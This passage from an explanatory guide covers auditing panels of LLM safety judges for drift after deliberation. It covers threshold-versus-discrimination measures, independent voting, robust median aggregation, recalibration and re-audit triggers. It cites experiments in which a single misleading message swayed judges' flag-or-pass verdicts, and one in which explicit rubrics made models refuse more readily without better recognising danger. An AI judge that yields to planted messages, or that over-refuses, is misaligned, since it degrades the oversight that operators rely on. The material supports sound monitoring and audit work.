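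If the operator has too few judges for this, a statistical adjustment can help. Hao and colleagues wanted to compare how often agents adopted right and wrong answers from their peers, but the agents in the two groups had different numbers of allies. They calculated both rates separately for agents with zero, one, two or three allies, then averaged the results using the same weights for both rates. After this adjustment, agents that saw their peers' reasoning adopted a correct answer 40.4% of the time when one was available, and a wrong one 32.1% of the time. An auditor could compare switches to "flag" and "pass" in the same way.

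### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

A panel that flags more items may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just need less evidence to flag one. With reference labels, an auditor can distinguish between these explanations using the two measures that Gupta and Tanwisuth applied to refusals, $d'$ for discrimination and $c$ for the threshold. A lower $c$ means the panel flags more readily.

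Suppose experts have labelled the 1,000 items, and half are harmful. Both of the deliberated panels below flag 40 more items than before:

| | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 300 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| After, with better discrimination | 350 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| After, with a lower threshold | 332 of 500 | 28 of 500 | 2.01 | 0.58 |

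The first panel catches more harm with fewer false alarms after deliberating, so undoing its drift would make it worse. The second catches more harmful items only because it has become more willing to flag any item, harmful or not.

These measures become infinite if a panel flags all or none of the items in a category, as Hu and Qu's panel did with harmless items. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flagged items in each category and 1 to the total number of items in that category.

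Good results on the labelled items may not carry over to new ones. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. An audit has to make the same distinction if the operator wants to predict drift on next month's cases.

### What to do when the panel drifts

#### Keep the votes independent

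The most direct remedy is to keep the judges from seeing each other's verdicts, or to use their saved solo verdicts as the official ones. Hu and Qu point out that this stops one misleading message from spreading to every judge. But the operator loses any benefit of discussion, which may be worth keeping in mixed panels because it sometimes improves accuracy there.

Hao and colleagues measured the trade-off for five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 exam questions. Tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, largely determine its running cost.

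| Method | Accuracy of the majority vote | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Votes after re-asking | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Votes after seeing the others' answers | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Votes after seeing answers and reasons | 77.4% | 7,019 |

*Agents received a second call only on questions where they had disagreed.*

Independent voting used half as many tokens as full debate and was about one point less accurate. Re-asking matched the accuracy of debate with much less compute. But Li and colleagues found re-asking 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate in all twelve of their settings. Both experiments used multiple-choice questions, so an operator should measure the difference in accuracy on the panel's own work before dropping discussion.

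Independent votes also preserve disagreement, which can show where the panel is likely to be wrong. In Shu's full set of 600 items, the majority of independent votes was right on 65.3% of the 98 items that split 4–3 and on 85.5% of the rest. A person reviewing only those 98 would have checked about one case in six. After three rounds of debate, the panel was unanimous on every remaining error among the items Shu could follow, so a reviewer looking for close votes would have found none of those errors.

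#### Remove strict and lenient roles

If swapping roles shows that the strict role causes the drift, giving every judge the same neutral instructions may be enough to correct it. This adds no running cost. In Song and colleagues' experiment, neutral pairs stayed much closer to a single judge's scores than strict and lenient pairs did. But the operator loses any strictness the role was meant to supply.

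#### Use robust aggregation

Averaging lets one extreme judge change the panel's score by any amount. ROPOLL, the method of Acharya and colleagues, replaces the average with the geometric median. If judges score an answer on several criteria, each judge's scores form a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. On a single scale, it is the ordinary median.

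Suppose three judges score an answer for accuracy and clarity, and give (3, 3), (3, 2) and (0, 5). The average is (2, 3.3), but the geometric median is (3, 3), so the third judge's odd combination has little effect.

Acharya and colleagues tested the method with 13 open-weight judges by corrupting some of their scores. In one test, they took 30% of the scores and set each criterion at random to the top or bottom of its scale. A panel of three fairly small judges then had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. On uncorrupted scores, the method increased the error by 0.9% in the median case and 6.4% at most. The calculation takes microseconds.

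ROPOLL protects a panel from a minority of bad scores. With three judges, it can fail if two are wrong in the same way. Acharya and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't directly apply to judges that debate. If discussion has made every judge harsher, the median will be harsher too.

#### Recalibrate the threshold

If labels show that only the threshold has moved, the operator can move it back by changing the pass mark or the number of votes needed for a flag. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes fourteen models that were too lenient before any discussion. When they checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs, they accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

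A majority vote still misestimated the share of valid feedback by as much as 14.8 percentage points. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected cut the largest error to 2.8 points. A statistical correction for each judge's bias cut it to 1.2 points, but the correction required about 200 hours of human labelling.

A panel that has become too harsh needs the opposite change, which is to require more votes for a flag, though this has limits. In Hu and Qu's experiment, requiring all six judges to agree on a flag would have cleared some of the harmless items that the panel flagged after the misleading message, but probably only by leaving the decision to the larger Qwen, which usually resisted the message.

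Rewriting the rubric can also move the threshold. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, just making the instructions more explicit led models to refuse more readily without reliably improving their ability to recognise danger. A new rubric may correct a shifted threshold, but it probably won't restore a panel's lost ability to tell cases apart.

#### Tell the judges to think independently

Corrective prompts are easy to add but unreliable. After the misleading message changed some of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts, Hu and Qu asked it a third time with one of three instructions. Telling it to think independently recovered 44% of the changed verdicts, telling it that it was accountable for its answer recovered 28%, and a general instruction to be vigilant recovered 19%.

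Even the best prompt left more than half of the changed verdicts uncorrected, and it wasn't the best on every dataset or in both directions. Hu and Qu tested only this model because only it had enough changed verdicts for a reliable estimate. Each correction also requires another call to every judge.

A prompt that makes judges resist their peers may block corrections as well as errors. Hao and colleagues tested an intervention that discouraged agents from adopting their peers' answers, whether or not those answers were right. It reduced both helpful and harmful changes and produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

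### When to repeat the audit

Operators should audit a panel again whenever they replace a model, even if accuracy on a benchmark hasn't changed. Among Shu's seven judges, the share of verdicts that changed after one round of debate ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. The judges' order from most to least changeable was almost the same when Shu instead showed them random verdicts attributed to invented peers. This result is tentative because it covers only seven models, but operators could use the same inexpensive test to decide which replacement to audit first. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so rerunning a small fixed set of items each month is a sensible precaution.

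A change to the rubric, the answer options or the software that reads them also requires a new audit, as the reversed question and the Yang study show. So does a change in the mix of cases. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges generally rated most queries in one misuse category as safe, but every judge rated fewer than 10% of the queries about violence as safe. If violent content became more common, the panel's initial splits would change, and its drift might change too.

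The last trigger is a change in what the judges read before voting, such as a new summary of the discussion, a longer history or a message from a senior reviewer. Hu and Qu recommend testing every judge both alone and with the material the panel will share. They suggest watching especially how much more readily a judge follows a push towards flagging than one towards passing, and how much its false alarms rise when it is asked again with silent peers.
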